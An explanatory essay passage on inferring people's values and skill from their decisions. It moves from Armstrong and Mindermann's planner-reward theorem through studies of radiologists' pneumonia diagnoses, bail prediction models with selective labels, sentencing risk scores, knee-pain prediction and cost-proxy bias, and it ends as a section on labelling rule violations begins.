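| Planner | Reward function | What the pair would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Produces π whatever the reward | Zero for everything | The radiologist cares about nothing and would write the same reports whatever was at stake |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action in π, 0 for all others | The radiologist wants to write exactly these reports and never makes a mistake |
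| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action in π, 0 for all others | The radiologist hates writing exactly these reports and always picks the worst option |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that we cannot rule out these absurd explanations by preferring simpler ones, as scientists do when several theories fit the same data. They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that can write it out. For any pair that fits the behaviour π, running p on R produces π, so no such pair can be much simpler than π itself. But a line or two of extra code is enough to build each degenerate pair from π, so these pairs are about as simple as an explanation can be.

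The true explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify the person's biases in detail, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for a box of chocolates, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but do not prove it. They do prove that simplicity cannot distinguish a goal from its opposite, because reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the program. The proofs assume a programming language in which such basic operations are short, as they are in ordinary languages.

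A machine that acts on the wrong explanation of a person's behaviour could do great harm, and hedging cannot rule this out. Whatever the machine does, its loss would be at least half the largest possible under some reward function that fits that behaviour.

In one of their examples, Alice holds a strong poker hand and Bob is betting confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and expect to win because her cards are strong. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and expect to lose because he seems confident. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. Someone who could inspect the steps of her reasoning might be able to tell which goal she had, provided they knew what each step referred to.

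Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a program needs "normative assumptions", beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They compare this conclusion to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. People must already share many such assumptions, because they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built some of these assumptions into a program. Their example is a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model can predict this person's next cigarette very well and still be wrong about what the person values. Their program allows for false beliefs and for temptation, where a reward looks larger when it is close. In one test, a simulated person ate at a doughnut shop on two trips out of three and at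 a vegetarian café on the other. The program gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café, while a version without temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. The researchers also showed similar routes to 120 people, who likewise gave their highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it.

The theorem shows that some assumption is necessary, but not how hard it is to find a good one. It is easy to accept that radiologists don't hate their own reports. Telling caution from poor eyesight is much harder, because both are common and believable.

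### Chest X-rays in the veterans' health system

The economists David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu tried to separate skill from priorities in a study published in 2022, using records of 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments run by the US Veterans Health Administration. *The role of diagnostic skill*, their summary for general readers in Microeconomic Insights, reports that moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile for how often they diagnose pneumonia to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%.

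Chan and colleagues found that, on average, radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed it more often. Most earlier research attributed differences between radiologists to preferences, assuming that all of them see the same thing in a film and some are more cautious. If that were so, the cautious ones would miss fewer cases, because they would leave only the patients with the least suspicious films untreated.

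To count misses, they needed to know what happened to patients after the radiologist's report. Pneumonia suits this because untreated patients soon develop clear symptoms. According to *Missed diagnoses*, an account from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Chan and Gentzkow are senior fellows, a radiologist had missed a case if the patient left without a diagnosis, came back within 10 days and then turned out to have pneumonia.

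The comparison also requires radiologists to see similar patients. A radiologist who got sicker patients than another could have more diagnoses and more misses without being any less skilled. In an emergency department, though, a patient's radiologist depends largely on who is working when the patient arrives. Chan and colleagues checked this with a long list of patient characteristics, which were strongly related to disease but did little to predict which radiologist a patient got.

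With similar patients, some comparisons of skill need very little theory. Let S be the share of patients who have pneumonia, D the share that a radiologist diagnoses and M the share that the radiologist misses. The radiologist catches S − M, so the false alarms are

D − (S − M) = D + M − S.

S is the same for any two radiologists who draw from the same pool of patients. If one has both a higher D and a higher M, that radiologist misses more ill patients and treats more healthy ones. This record is worse no matter how the two errors are weighed, so the radiologist must be less skilled. The same follows if the radiologist diagnoses slightly fewer patients than the other but misses so many more that D + M is still higher.

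To measure priorities as well, Chan and colleagues used a fuller model, in which each radiologist forms an impression of how likely each patient is to have pneumonia and diagnoses everyone above a cut-off. Skill is the correlation between that impression and the patient's real condition. The cut-off depends on how much worse the radiologist considers a miss than a false alarm.

The average correlation was 0.85, ranging from 0.76 at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th. The average radiologist treated a miss as 6.71 times as bad as a false alarm, with a range of 5.60 to 7.91 between the same percentiles. By the threshold formula, most radiologists were willing to treat a patient once the chance of pneumonia reached a level between 11% and 15%. This range is much narrower than the gap between India and Bangladesh in the tuberculosis survey.

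Chan and colleagues estimate that if all the radiologists had the same skill, their diagnosis rates would vary 39% less and their miss rates 78% less. If they all had the same priorities, their diagnosis rates would vary 29% less, and their miss rates would vary about as much as before. The two figures for diagnosis rates need not add up to 100%, because each is the effect of removing only one of the two differences.

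### Why weaker readers diagnose more

Two radiologists with the same priorities can have very different diagnosis rates. Suppose each sees 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have pneumonia. Both count a miss as seven times as bad as a false alarm, so both treat anyone whose chance of pneumonia is above 1/8, or 12.5%.

The skilled radiologist can sort almost all the films into two piles. The suspicious pile contains films from 95 ill patients and 45 healthy ones, and the clear pile contains films from 5 ill patients and 855 healthy ones. The weaker radiologist's suspicious pile comes from 60 ill and 40 healthy patients, the clear pile from 10 ill and 700 healthy, and a third pile of doubtful films from 30 ill and 160 healthy. The chance of pneumonia in the doubtful pile is 30 out of 190, or about 16%, which is above the treatment threshold, so the weaker radiologist treats every patient in that pile.

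| | Skilled radiologist | Weaker radiologist | Weaker radiologist, treating only the suspicious pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients diagnosed | 140 | 290 | 100 |
| Cases missed | 5 | 10 | 40 |
| False alarms | 45 | 200 | 40 |
| Total harm (7 per miss, 1 per false alarm) | 80 | 270 | 320 |

The weaker radiologist diagnoses pneumonia in twice as many patients and still misses twice as many cases. But the last column shows that diagnosing fewer patients would make things worse. Gentzkow told SIEPR that a doctor has to be very good "to know when not to do things".

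The direction of the effect depends on how bad each error is relative to the other. If the two were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%, and the weaker radiologist would diagnose only the 100 suspicious patients, fewer than the skilled one. The effect also has a limit, since someone who could see nothing in the films would give every patient a 10% chance of pneumonia, below the original 12.5% threshold, and would diagnose nobody.

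Hospitals that want consistent care might require all radiologists to diagnose at a similar rate. When Chan and colleagues simulated a uniform standard, needless diagnoses fell but missed cases rose, and patients were worse off overall. Adjusting the standard to each radiologist's skill produced only a modest gain, and hospitals seldom know how skilled each radiologist is. The largest gain came from raising the skill of the weakest quarter of radiologists to the 25th percentile. Chan and colleagues scored every outcome by the average radiologist's priorities, so a health service more worried about overuse of antibiotics could rank the policies differently.

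A much smaller study of ultrasound scans supports the same conclusion about skill but also suggests that examiners' thresholds really differ. *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* compared six examiners who classified salivary gland tumours as malignant or benign. The two who were worst at telling them apart, with scores of 0.97 and 0.83 against 2.52 for the best, were also the most willing to say "malignant".

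Lower skill does not fully explain this. In the standard model behind these scores, an examiner's best cut-off depends on how bad each kind of error is and how common malignant tumours are, and the result is divided by the skill score. Lower skill should therefore push the cut-off further from neutral but never across it. The two weakest examiners leaned towards "malignant", the fourth was near neutral, and the two just above the fourth in skill leaned towards "benign". This suggests that the examiners also weighed the errors differently or expected different shares of malignant tumours, though six examiners are too few to be sure.

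### How far outcomes answer the theorem

Chan and colleagues do not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because their analysis combines behaviour with outcomes, near-random assignment and an assumption that radiologists make sensible use of what they see.

Their conclusions about skill depend least on that last assumption. Anyone can check from the records that one radiologist has more misses and more false alarms than another. But the records do not strictly establish what the radiologists want, because a radiologist who wished to harm patients, and was very bad at it, could produce the same reports and outcomes. To rule this out, we have to assume that radiologists would rather treat ill patients than healthy ones, which few people would dispute.

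The ratio of 6.71 is less secure. Suppose a radiologist considers a miss three times as bad as a false alarm, and so starts treating at a 25% chance of pneumonia, but believes every patient's chance is double its true value. This radiologist will start treating at a true chance of 12.5%, and a researcher who assumes accurate beliefs will infer a ratio of 7. This is the theorem's difficulty on a smaller scale, because a mistaken belief and a strong fear of missing cases lead to the same reports and the same outcomes.

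Chan and colleagues accept that what they call preferences may include personal biases and outside incentives, such as fear of a lawsuit. They also note that "skill" may include effort, or the quality of the information that colleagues pass on. The more accurate radiologists in their data wrote shorter reports but spent longer on them. A lack of ability and a lack of time would both appear as low skill, though a hospital would respond to them differently.

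The count of missed cases also leaves out patients who recovered at home without treatment or went to a hospital outside the veterans' system.

Some legal decisions have outcomes that allow a similar analysis, and the economist Ashesh Rambachan uses such outcomes to test for mistakes in judges' bail decisions. Many other legal decisions don't. If one judge rules for tenants more often than another, this may reflect a different view of what fairness requires or a weaker grasp of tenancy law. There is no later evidence of which judge was right comparable to a patient returning with a symptom within 10 days. A higher court may reverse the ruling, but its decision also reflects both skill and values.

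### Learning from imperfect experts

Recent research looks for weaker assumptions that still let a program learn something about an expert's values. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) studied yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, such as whether to diagnose a disease, and found that uncertainty makes people's priorities easier to identify. If every film showed either a 1% or a 99% chance of pneumonia, radiologists with thresholds of 10% and 50% would write the same reports. Their reports would differ only on films where the chance falls between those thresholds. Laidlaw and Russell also show that, under certain conditions, an observer can recover the trade-off exactly even when the person does not decide optimally. In a hospital, though, the observer would need a good estimate of the chance of pneumonia for each film, which the reports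 alone cannot provide.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, combine demonstrations from several imperfect experts. For each expert, someone must set an upper limit on how far that expert falls short of the best possible behaviour. The method then discards every reward function under which the expert would exceed that limit. Adding another expert can only shrink the remaining set. No expert has to be nearly perfect, provided that the experts' behaviour varies enough to rule out the wrong reward functions.

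The declared figures would be hard to obtain for radiologists, because working out how far a radiologist falls short requires first deciding how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, which is what the method was supposed to find out. A generous guess won't exclude the true answer but rules out little, and one that is too strict can exclude it. A reward function that values every action equally can't be ruled out this way, since nobody can fall short of it, so Kim and colleagues need further conditions to exclude it.

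Experts also change as they learn. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning to act well, such as a trainee radiologist. If the observer assumes only that the trainee's average shortfall shrinks towards zero, the observer can learn which action is best. They prove that, under this assumption, no method is guaranteed to learn how much better that action is than the alternatives. A hospital would need to know the size of that difference if, for example, it switched to an antibiotic with worse side effects and had to decide whether doubtful cases were still worth treating.

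The observer can learn more by assuming that the trainee is noisily rational and has increasingly accurate estimates of what each action is worth. The frequency of the trainee's errors then indicates how far apart they think the options are in value. Someone who chooses one option in 99 cases out of 100 must consider it far better than the other, while someone who chooses it in 55 must think the two are close. The extra knowledge comes entirely from the assumption about errors, which would be wrong for a trainee who makes the same mistake every time.

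### A model trained only on the reports

Suppose a developer trains a model to reproduce the reports of the two radiologists in the worked example. The 2,000 reports include 430 diagnoses of pneumonia, of which 290 come from the weaker radiologist. In 245 of the 430, the patient was healthy. Another 15 patients had pneumonia but are labelled "healthy".

The model would probably remove some noise, as Goldberg's equations did for the psychologists. If radiologists make random errors or have different personal habits, a model trained on many of them will smooth out much of this variation and may read films better than the average radiologist. It will still keep any mistake that most of them share.

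The model will also learn caution it may not need. The weaker radiologist treated all 190 doubtful patients because their films looked alike. A model that reads films more accurately might be able to pick out the 30 who were ill, but its training would reward it for reporting pneumonia in all 190.

The model's output is easy to misread, too. A score of 30% for a film means that about three in ten radiologists would report pneumonia, and the true chance of the disease might be only 8%. A hospital that considers a miss seven times as bad as a false alarm should treat patients whose chance of pneumonia is above 12.5%. If it applied that threshold to the score, it would treat this patient, although 8% is below the threshold. The radiologists had already allowed for the harm of a miss when they wrote their reports, so the hospital would be counting that harm twice.

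Recording which radiologist wrote each report would let the developer see who diagnosed pneumonia more often, but not why. Records of return visits would help more, because the developer could correct the labels of ill patients who were sent home and came back. The 245 false alarms would still be mislabelled, because a healthy patient who takes antibiotics and stays well looks the same in the records as an ill patient whom the antibiotics cured.

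## Bail and knee X-rays: training on outcomes instead of expert decisions

A developer can set the radiologists' labels aside, rather than correct them with records of return visits, and train a model on what happened afterwards. But the experts may have weighed things that the chosen outcome leaves out.

### A model that predicts missed court dates

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Guilt and punishment are decided later. In most states the judge considers the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime. New York law allowed judges to consider only the risk of a missed court date, which made bail there one of the few legal decisions that depended, at least officially, on a single prediction.

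In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) obtained New York City arrest records for the years 2008 to 2013, in which 758,027 people faced a bail decision. Judges released 73.6% of the defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. The researchers trained a model on the released defendants to predict missed court dates from age, current charge and criminal record. The model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions, and each new tree is trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

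On cases not used in training, the model estimated a 62.6% chance of missing court for the 1% of defendants it rated riskiest. Judges released 48.5% of this group, and 56.3% of those released missed court.

These figures don't prove that the judges misjudged the risk. A judge who thinks that jailing someone needlessly is twice as bad as a missed court date has a decision threshold of 2 / (2 + 1), or 67%, and would knowingly release a defendant with a 60% risk of missing court. To tell a high threshold from a bad prediction, Kleinberg and colleagues had to compare judges with one another, but first they had to deal with a gap in the data.

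### Selective labels

When a judge detains someone, nobody finds out whether that person would have come back to court. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) uses bail to illustrate this "selective labels" problem, which arises whenever a human decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome. A model trained on the known outcomes learns only about the kind of people judges release.

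Suppose 1,000 defendants have the same age, charge and record, so a model cannot tell them apart. The judge can see that 600 of them have relatives in the courtroom, a fact missing from their files. Of the defendants with relatives present, 10% would miss court if released, compared with 40% of the others. The judge releases most of the defendants with relatives present and few of the others.

| | Defendants | Released | Released and missed court | Detained | Detained, but would have missed court |
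|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relatives in court | 600 | 540 | 54 | 60 | 6 |
| No relatives in court | 400 | 100 | 40 | 300 | 120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 640 | 94 | 360 | 126 |

The court's records contain only the bottom row, without its last number. Of the 640 released defendants, 94, or 14.7%, miss court, so the model gives everyone with this record a risk of 14.7%. Of the 360 detained defendants, 126, or 35%, would miss court if released. If the court released all 1,000 because the model rated them low-risk, it would expect 147 missed dates and get 220.

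The error comes from the judge's skill in choosing whom to release. If the judge had chosen at random, the people released and the people detained would be alike, and the model's estimate would be about right.

Data from a more lenient judge can narrow the gap. Suppose another judge sees 1,000 similar defendants and releases 900, of whom 183 miss court. Releasing the other 100 would have added between 0 and 100 missed dates, for a total between 183 and 283. The first judge's defendants would have produced a similar total if all of them had been released. The people that judge did release missed 94 dates, so the 360 detained would have missed between 89 and 189. That puts their risk between 25% and 53%, so the model's estimate of 14.7% is clearly too low for them.

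This reasoning requires the two judges to see similar defendants. In New York, which judge a defendant sees depends largely on who is working that day, just as assignment does in the veterans' emergency departments.

### Strict and lenient judges

If two judges rank defendants by risk in the same order and differ only in their thresholds, the stricter one will detain everyone the lenient one would, plus the next riskiest people. Kleinberg and colleagues divided judges into five groups by leniency. The most lenient group released 82.9% of defendants, and the next group released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If the second group had followed the model's ranking, all of its extra detentions would have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants. Only a third did, and the rest were spread across the whole range of predicted risk.

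To find out whose ranking was better, Kleinberg and colleagues started with the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released. Their outcomes are known, and someone in jail cannot miss court, so the researchers could calculate what would have happened if the court had detained some of them as well. They tried choosing these extra people by predicted risk. They also trained a model to predict whether a judge would release a defendant, without using the outcomes. The table compares both with what the second group of judges achieved.

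| Who chooses the extra people to detain | Fall in missed court dates from detaining 6.6 points more | Extra detention needed for a 9.9% fall |
|---|---|---|
| The judges | 9.9% | 6.6 points |
| The model of the judges' decisions | 13.4% | 4.7 points |
| The model of missed court dates | 20.1% | 2.8 points |

The model of the judges did better than the judges because it left out their inconsistency, which is also why Goldberg's equations did better than the psychologists. Even models trained on a single judge's cases did better than the actual decisions. Across all the groups, copying the judges achieved roughly half of the improvement that came from training on outcomes, and the other half required information that the judges' decisions did not contain.

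People released by the most lenient judges missed court at least as often as people with similar files released by stricter judges. This suggests that the lenient judges weren't unusually good at spotting dangers that the files don't show, a skill that could have explained some of these results.

Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that what judges noticed in the courtroom that wasn't in the file, such as a defendant's manner, did more harm than good on average. But they measure harm by missed court dates. A judge who releases a mother because her child is seriously ill may have correctly judged how likely she was to miss court, and released her anyway for the child's sake.

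The study's best-known results come from a more ambitious simulation, in which the model decides every case. The published version, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), reports that the model could cut crime by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or cut detention by up to 41.9% without more crime. "Crime" in the New York figures means missed court dates. An ordinary regression achieved most of the gain, and the model's gain was only 25% larger.

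This simulation releases some people whom the judges detained, so the researchers had to estimate whether they would have missed court. They first assumed that these people would behave like released defendants with similar files, an assumption that fails in the example with the relatives. They then went to the opposite extreme and assumed that everyone the most lenient judges detained would have missed court. Even then, the model would reduce missed dates by about 14% (58% of the original reduction), or the number of people in jail by about 19% (44% of the original reduction).

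The gains also assume that judges would always follow the model. The gains were smaller in a separate set of 151,461 felony cases from 40 large counties across the country, where the model would have cut crime by 18.8% or detention by 24.5%. The measure of crime in this set also included new arrests.

### What the risk of missing court leaves out

A model can beat judges at predicting missed court dates and still make worse decisions if the judges also had other goals. Kleinberg and colleagues call this omitted payoff bias. For example, a judge may worry about violence even where missed court dates are the only risk named in the law.

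The researchers checked several such possibilities. Releasing as many defendants as the judges did, but choosing those with the lowest predicted risk of missing court, would also have reduced new arrests by 11% and arrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13%. A model trained to predict those three crimes instead would have reduced arrests for them by 57%. Defendants who are likely to miss court are also more likely to be arrested again, so a model trained on either target improves on the judges' decisions. But a community that cares mostly about violence would prevent much less of it by using the model trained on missed court dates.

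The model did not use race, but 90.1% of the people it would have jailed were Black or Hispanic, compared with 88.9% of those the judges jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues could keep the number jailed from each group at the judges' level with almost no loss of accuracy. But matching the judges is not a demanding standard. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) attribute two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City to the judges' decisions rather than to differences in risk. Leaving race out of a model does not guarantee equal treatment, because Black and white defendants who are equally likely to return may have different criminal records.

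Judges may also care about a defendant's job or family, which the data do not include. To address this, Kleinberg and colleagues rely on a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia in which 8 of 16 judges, chosen at random, received guidelines based on predicted risk. Those judges released more low-risk defendants and fewer high-risk ones. The researchers argue that judges who were already achieving what they wanted would have ignored the guidelines. This evidence is suggestive, but a judge may also follow an official guideline because it offers some protection if a release goes wrong.

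### Mistakes or unobserved preferences?

In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, the economist Ashesh Rambachan (2022) tests how far preferences and private information, rather than mistakes, can explain a judge's decisions. Rambachan first shows that such a test is impossible without assumptions. If a judge's preferences can depend on everything in the file, or if nothing is assumed about how detained defendants would have behaved if released, then any set of decisions could be right by the judge's own standards. This result is close to the theorem about planners and rewards.

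Rambachan solves this by assuming that some facts affect a judge's decision only by changing the judge's prediction of whether the defendant will miss court. For example, a judge may dislike jailing young people and accept more risk from a defendant of 20 than from one of 50. But a missed court date in the past should matter only as a sign that the defendant may miss another.

Among defendants of the same age and race, the judge should then release those whose estimated risk of missing court is below a single threshold and detain those above it. If the judge's estimates are accurate on average, the released defendants must miss court at a rate below that threshold, and the detained defendants would have missed court at a rate above it if released.

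In the earlier example, the 360 detained defendants had a risk of at most 53%. Suppose the same judge also released people of the same age and race with much worse records, and 60% of them missed court. The releases would make sense only if the judge's threshold for detention were at least 60%, and the detentions only if it were at most 53%. No single threshold could justify both, whatever the judge saw in the courtroom.

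Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied the test to the 25 judges with the most cases, who together had decided 243,118. At least 20% of these judges made systematic prediction mistakes, the same minimum that Rambachan (2024), the published version of the original paper, reports for New York City. The other judges may have made mistakes too, but some combination of preferences and private information could explain their decisions. The estimate held under several assumptions about which facts a judge may care about directly, such as race alone or race and age.

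The judges who failed the test treated the safest and riskiest defendants as more alike than they were. This agrees with what Kleinberg and colleagues found but rests on weaker assumptions, since the analysis allows each judge to have different preferences and see different things.

A judge's compassion can still be counted as error in this test. The mother with a sick child may be more likely to miss a court date, because the child could need her that day, but jailing her would also do more harm. A judge who releases her accepts a known risk. If there were many such cases and the family circumstances were missing from the files, the judge would appear to have underestimated the risk. Rambachan and Ludwig acknowledge this problem with family circumstances, and they say the 20% depends on their assumptions about preferences. New York also changed its bail law in 2019, so the estimate describes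 an earlier system.

Rambachan's simulations support a limited use of the model. Replacing judges' decisions only where they made systematic mistakes about very low or very high risks never worsened the results and sometimes improved them by up to 20%. When the model made all of those judges' decisions, the results could be up to 25% worse, depending on how harmful one considers jail compared with a missed court date. Rambachan calculated both figures under the least favourable assumption about what detained defendants would have done, so the worse results may partly reflect missing data rather than the judges' skill.

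### Risk scores in sentencing

Sentencing is much less suited to this approach than bail. A judge choosing a sentence may consider the risk of another crime, but also what the offender deserves, whether the offender shows remorse and whether the sentence will deter others. Kleinberg and colleagues write that it would be foolish to claim an improvement in sentencing just because a model predicted reoffending better.

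Pruss (2021) goes further in *Mechanical Jurisprudence and Domain Distortion*, arguing that risk scores change what people take sentencing to be about. COMPAS, a widely used tool, compares 137 facts about a defendant, including questionnaire answers, with those of past reoffenders. The judge receives the resulting risk score, from 1 to 10, before passing sentence.

Suppose two people commit the same burglary, and one has a higher score because he is younger and has no job. Giving him a longer sentence makes little sense as punishment for the burglary. It makes sense only if the purpose of a sentence is to prevent future crime. Philosophers and lawyers have argued for centuries about whether it is, and a court that relies on the score has taken a side, perhaps without discussing it. Pruss does not argue for either side.

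Pruss also claims that the tools presuppose formalism, the view that judges should decide by legal rules and precedent alone. Legal realists reply that judges also respond to fairness, sympathy and consequences, and many of them think judges should. Pruss argues that a score is always the same for the same inputs, which leaves no room to reinterpret a rule as circumstances change. This argument is less convincing, because calculating a risk score doesn't involve interpreting a legal rule. The score is closer to a doctor's prognosis, which a judge can use in a formalist or a realist way. The argument would be stronger if judges simply passed the sentence that the score indicated, and Pruss accepts that its practical importance depends on how much judges rely on the score.

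Courts have relied on that distinction. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected an appeal from Eric Loomis, who had received a high COMPAS score and a harsh sentence. The court held that using the score was acceptable because it was not the only basis for the decision. The sentencing judge said the sentence would have been the same without it.

Risk scores seem to have had little effect on most decisions. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the mostly American research on risk tools in criminal courts and found at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, partly because judges often override the tools. This weakens Pruss's practical worry, although a small effect on average sentences would not show whether judges had begun to think differently about what a sentence is for. The modest effects also mean that courts have mostly not seen the gains found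 in the bail simulations.

Most of the tools that courts use are also simpler than the debate suggests. They are points systems, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one real use of modern machine learning, by Pennsylvania's parole board. A common measure of accuracy is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to someone who goes on to miss court or reoffend than to someone who does not, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Bail tools score between 0.64 and 0.73. The New York model scored 0.71, so its advantage over the judges came as much from the judges' poor ranking as from the model's precision.

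It is harder to say whether judges should override the tools less often, because comparisons of tools and people have given mixed results and an override may reflect either useful knowledge or bias. Pruss cites early studies from Kentucky in which judges were more likely to overrule a low-risk score, and impose harsher conditions, when the defendant was Black. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) developed a way to make the check on exceptions that Meehl had called for. Their method measures whether overrides make bail decisions more accurate, even though the outcomes of detained defendants are missing.

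### Patients' pain as the target

In medicine, patients can sometimes report the outcome themselves. Radiologists grade the severity of knee arthritis by signs on the X-ray, such as a narrowed joint, using a scale that doctors developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients, even when their X-rays receive the same grade. Many researchers concluded that the extra pain came from causes outside the knee, such as stress.

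In 2021 the computer scientist Emma Pierson and four colleagues tested this explanation by training a neural network to predict a patient's own pain score from an X-ray. The scores came from a questionnaire about pain during everyday movements, such as straightening the knee. They trained the network on 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 people who had arthritis or were at high risk of it, then tested the network on 1,295 other people.

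Black patients in the test group reported pain 10.6 points worse on a 100-point scale than other patients did. Among patients with the same radiologist's grade, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grades explained only 9% of it. Among patients with the same score from the network, the gap was 6.1 points, so the scores explained 43% of it, 4.7 times as much as the grades. The scores also explained more of the pain gap between richer and poorer patients, about twice as much as the grades did.

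Because the network's only input was the X-ray, this result suggests that much of the unexplained pain comes from something visible in the knee. The network also predicted pain better than the grades did among patients of the same race, which is evidence that it wasn't just inferring race from the image and predicting pain from that.

The selective labels problem hardly arises here, because the study collected X-rays and pain scores from all its participants, whatever their doctors had decided. According to National Academies slides on the study, every hospital has X-rays with a radiologist's interpretation, but X-rays matched with patients' experience of pain are much harder to find. A developer who uses the data at hand will therefore usually end up training on the expert's judgement.

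The network also explained more of the racial gap when it was trained on a diverse set of patients. When Pierson and colleagues removed all the Black patients from the training data, it explained 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grades did, compared with 4.9 times as much when they trained it on a diverse set of the same size.

*Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, a review of the field, notes that the network's training also included predicting 19 features that radiologists look for. The radiologists' detailed observations thus helped to build a model whose results differed from their overall grades. Dawes described a similar case in which doctors' detailed coding of biopsies was more useful than their overall ratings.

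If surgeons chose patients for knee replacement by severe pain plus a severe score from the network, rather than severe pain plus a severe grade, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify would double from 11% to 22%. But the network predicts who is in pain now, not who would have less pain after an operation. It also accounts for only 16% of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10% for the grades, and nobody knows which features of the knee it uses.

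### When cost stands in for need

Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist who worked on both the bail and knee studies, also helped expose a well-known failure of training on outcomes. American health systems use software to find patients who would benefit from extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used program that predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. Its developers treated predicted cost as a measure of how much care the patient needed.

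The program predicted cost fairly well for both Black and white patients. The full study, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's data science reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, shows how the bias arose anyway. At the score where patients qualified automatically for extra help, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Among patients with the same number of illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. They used less care, perhaps because it was harder for them to reach or because they trusted doctors less. Predicting cost more accurately would only have reproduced this difference more closely.

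Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that giving equally sick patients equal priority would have raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models that differed only in their target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic illnesses that flared up during the year. Both models were trained correctly and without race as an input, so the difference came entirely from the choice of target.

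Doctors reviewed many of the patients before enrolment and could consider other information, but they did not make up for this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and selecting those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost. HealthExec reports that this reduced the bias by 84%.

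There were reasons to choose cost, since health systems run these programs partly to save money and sicker patients usually do cost more. The score would have been suitable if saving money had been the only aim, but it was a mistake to use it as a measure of need.

Criminal records have the same problem. A court may want to know who will commit another crime, but its data show only who was arrested. If the police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will look riskier than people elsewhere who behave the same way. A missed court date is also an imperfect sign of flight, because the file may not distinguish someone who left the state from someone who mixed up the day.

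### When an outcome corrects the expert

In both cases the outcome measures something the expert was trying to get right, so learning how their decisions turned out over many cases could give experts good reason to change how they decide. A single case proves little, because a patient with a 10% risk sometimes does fall ill. But a radiologist who learned that many knees graded as mild were very painful, and that the X-rays showed why, would have good reason to grade differently. A bail judge should also reconsider if they learned that the people they released missed court more often than the people they jailed would have.

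A sentencing judge might react differently. If the judge were told that most of the people they had imprisoned for serious assaults would never have offended again, they could reply that the sentences were punishment for the assaults. A model trained on reoffending would treat those sentences as errors and leave out the judge's reason for them.

Training on an outcome can also leave out something the decision should consider, even when the decision is otherwise well suited to prediction. A model trained on missed court dates would give the mother with a sick child a high risk score, and might be right. But if the court jailed everyone above a fixed score, it would ignore the judge's reason for releasing her. The court could instead use the model only to estimate her risk, and let the judge apply a higher threshold and record why. Other judges could then see that the judge had knowingly accepted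 the risk, and could disagree about whether a sick child was reason enough.

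## Rule violations: how the question put to labellers changes the standard

For many rules, such as a school dress code that bans short skirts, later events won't show whether someone broke the rule. A developer who wants a model to detect violations therefore usually has to pay people to label examples. One common-sense method is to ask the labellers only about the facts, such as whether the skirt is short, and let a program apply the rule.

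*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether asking people which banned features are present gives the same verdicts as asking them directly whether something breaks the rule. The researchers wrote four simple codes based on real ones: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building and guidelines for forum comments. Each code bans three features, any one of which is a violation. The pet code, for example, excludes dogs that are large, not well groomed or aggressive-looking. For each code, the researchers picked 2,000 photographs or comments in which at least one banned feature could arguably be present.

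In the factual condition, people said whether each of the three features was present, without knowing that a rule existed. In the rule condition, other people read the code, said whether the item violated it and then marked which features justified their answer. A third group answered the factual questions with context, such as that the clothes were for an office or school. Twenty people labelled each item in each condition. In all, 3,373 people in the United States and Canada took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

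### One dog under both questions

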